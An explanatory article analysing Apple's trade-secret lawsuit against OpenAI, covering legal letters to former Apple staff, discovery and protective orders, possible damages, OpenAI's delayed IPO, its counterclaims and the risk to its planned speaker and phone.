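Shortly after suing OpenAI, Apple sent legal letters to about 40 of its former employees who now work there. In the letters, Apple's lawyers told them to preserve documents and communications and demanded to meet them, according to a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times as *Apple targets dozens of OpenAI employees with legal letters* (2026). The recipients were about a tenth of the former Apple employees at OpenAI. MacRumors' *Apple Sends Legal Letters to Dozens of OpenAI Employees* (2026) reports that Apple suspected people besides those named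 in its complaint had taken information.

Letters like these are not court orders, so the employees could refuse to meet Apple's lawyers. But deleting anything would be very unwise, because Apple could later sue them or make them testify. Some may also want their own lawyers, because OpenAI's lawyers represent OpenAI, which might want to blame an employee who turned out to have kept Apple files.

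Apple may have had a good reason to send the letters, since people lose or delete messages, but the letters could also frighten engineers who did nothing wrong. The October order covers only 14 employees' devices, so most of the 40 recipients do not appear to be central to Apple's case.

The direct demands on Tan's time are fairly small. Federal rules normally limit a deposition to one day of seven hours. He also has to prepare for it, search for documents and meet his lawyers, and he is also a defendant in the iyO trademark case. This comes while OpenAI should be preparing its first device for mass production. Several former senior Apple employees could have to testify if the case goes to trial, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple sues OpenAI over alleged theft of trade secrets*.

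OpenAI would lose much more if a judge kept Tan away from a certain supplier or component. OpenAI might even impose that restriction itself to avoid accidentally breaking the October order.

The lawsuit could also make it harder for OpenAI to hire engineers from Apple, as iClarified's *Apple Lawsuit Threatens to Derail OpenAI's Push for an iPhone Rival* (2026) suggested three days after Apple sued. Weak evidence suggests that such hiring has slowed. Apple said in July that more than 400 of its former employees worked at OpenAI, and OpenAI still gave the figure as 400 in November. But these are round numbers, and the companies may have counted differently. Future hiring would be safer if OpenAI's interviewers told candidates in writing not to bring Apple parts or discuss unreleased products.

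### What could Apple learn about OpenAI's plans?

In discovery, each side has to give the other relevant documents, even ones that contain secrets. Axios warned in September that Apple and OpenAI, two of the most secretive companies in technology, might have to reveal how they recruit people and develop hardware.

Courts limit the damage with protective orders, which restrict who may see documents and what they may do with them. The Northern District of California publishes a model order for cases about trade secrets. It has two main levels:

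- **Confidential** documents may go to employees who need them for the case.
- **Highly Confidential – Attorneys' Eyes Only** documents may go only to outside lawyers, the court, approved experts and a few others. In-house lawyers can see them only if the order allows it and they take no part in competitive decisions.

Before showing a highly confidential document to an expert, a company must normally identify the expert to the other side, which can then object. Everyone who receives the documents may use them only for the case. If an order like this applies, Apple's outside lawyers could study drawings of OpenAI's speaker, but Apple's product designers could not.

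Confidential information shared in a lawsuit does sometimes leak. In 2014 a magistrate judge in San Jose ordered Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to pay more than $2 million in costs after it let Samsung employees see confidential terms of an Apple patent license. Penalties like that discourage carelessness, but they don't erase what a rival has already learned.

Davila has also refused, for now, to give Apple the files from OpenAI's hardware research. But some of the employees' devices that Apple's expert can inspect may contain OpenAI's plans.

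OpenAI may reveal more about its devices in its own public filings, as it did in the iyO case when it disclosed the earliest date its first device would ship. Its counterclaims against Apple create a similar risk, because OpenAI must now explain which parts of its hardware plans are secret and why they are valuable. It can do that in sealed documents, but judges are reluctant to keep much of a trial secret. By July 2027, though, the first device may already be on sale, which would make its details much less valuable to Apple.

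### Damages and the planned share sale

OpenAI can probably afford to lose the lawsuit. Waymo received 0.34% of Uber in their settlement. The same share of OpenAI would be worth about $2.9 billion at the $852 billion valuation reported in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, though there is no particular reason to expect Apple to receive the same share. A settlement that large would not by itself stop OpenAI from making devices.

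OpenAI's plans to go public complicate matters. On June 8, 2026, the company said it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a US company files before an initial public offering (IPO). It had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

The lawsuit does not seem to be why OpenAI later delayed its IPO. By June 29, before Apple sued, OpenAI was considering waiting until 2027 to go public because Sam Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026). In August, the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026).

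In September, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. He said the company still had a lot to do on safety and alignment (making AI behave as people intend) (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). He also called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). The June report supports the view that OpenAI had reasons to wait other than the lawsuit, though a chief executive might prefer not to blame a lawsuit.

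Even so, the dispute has "put a cloud over" OpenAI as it seeks a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to the October Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. OpenAI will have to describe important lawsuits and its main business risks in its S-1, and it would probably have to warn investors that it could owe damages, redesign a product or lose suppliers.

OpenAI wrote in an August blog post that it does not have any of Apple's trade secrets. Its lawyers will want much better evidence before they let it repeat that claim in an S-1, because investors can sue if the filing is misleading. The forensic inspections may therefore matter to the share sale as well as to the case. OpenAI might settle before going public, and Apple could ask for more if it knew that OpenAI was in a hurry.

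### What could OpenAI gain from its counterclaims?

OpenAI's counterclaims could help its devices in three ways, though perhaps not soon enough for the first one.

A judge could order Apple to stop threatening suppliers, or to stop asking them which of their workers have been on OpenAI projects. That might let a factory move OpenAI's work back to the day shift. But suppliers could still refuse OpenAI's orders, and those that depend on Apple might do so. An early agreement with Apple on how suppliers should keep the two companies' work separate would probably help OpenAI more in practice.

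If OpenAI proves that a former employee presented its plans to senior Apple staff, a judge could bar Apple from using the information and might stop the people who saw the presentation from working on a competing product. Apple says it has policies to stop staff from using a former employer's confidential information, according to Claims Journal. Such an order would matter more for OpenAI's later devices, because the first will no longer be a secret once it is on sale.

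**Bargaining power** may be the most useful of the three. Until November, only OpenAI had to worry about losing. Now Apple has to let OpenAI's lawyers question it about the presentation and its dealings with suppliers, which could make Apple more willing to settle. But if OpenAI's evidence about the presentation is weak, Apple will have little reason to concede much.

### Could the lawsuit cripple OpenAI's hardware business?

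Apple writes in its complaint that OpenAI's hardware business is "rotten to its core", as quoted in Semafor's *Apple sues OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets*. The journalist Lance Ulanoff wrote that the accusations, if true, could "doom" that business. For this to happen, Apple would probably have to show that many parts of OpenAI's devices use its trade secrets. OpenAI might then have to replace several parts at once, possibly with new suppliers and without some of its best engineers.

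Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told Reuters that OpenAI would have a problem if it was using confidential documents, but he did not predict the end of its hardware business. If only a few documents influenced a few parts, a judge could deal with only those parts of the device.

HotHardware's *OpenAI Blasts 'Careless' Apple Lawsuit In Fiery Public Response* instead describes the lawsuit and Apple's demand for early depositions as a way to throw "sand in the gears" of a rival. That description seems more accurate so far. OpenAI has had to spend money and management time on the case, and it says suppliers have become harder to work with, but its first device is still due in 2027, as it was before Apple sued.

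Problems unrelated to Apple could also delay OpenAI's speaker, so a late release would not necessarily be due to the lawsuit. The Financial Times report in The Irish Times describes difficulties with the assistant's personality, with privacy and with finding chips powerful enough to run OpenAI's models on a mass-market device.

The phone may be at greater risk than the speaker. Claims Journal reports that people at OpenAI regard the speaker as different from anything Apple is about to release. A phone, however, needs many of the things Apple lists as secrets, including compact circuit boards, batteries and displays, and Liu and Tan both worked on the iPhone. But the phone is not expected before late 2027, which gives OpenAI more time to replace a disputed part before the factory cuts its molds.
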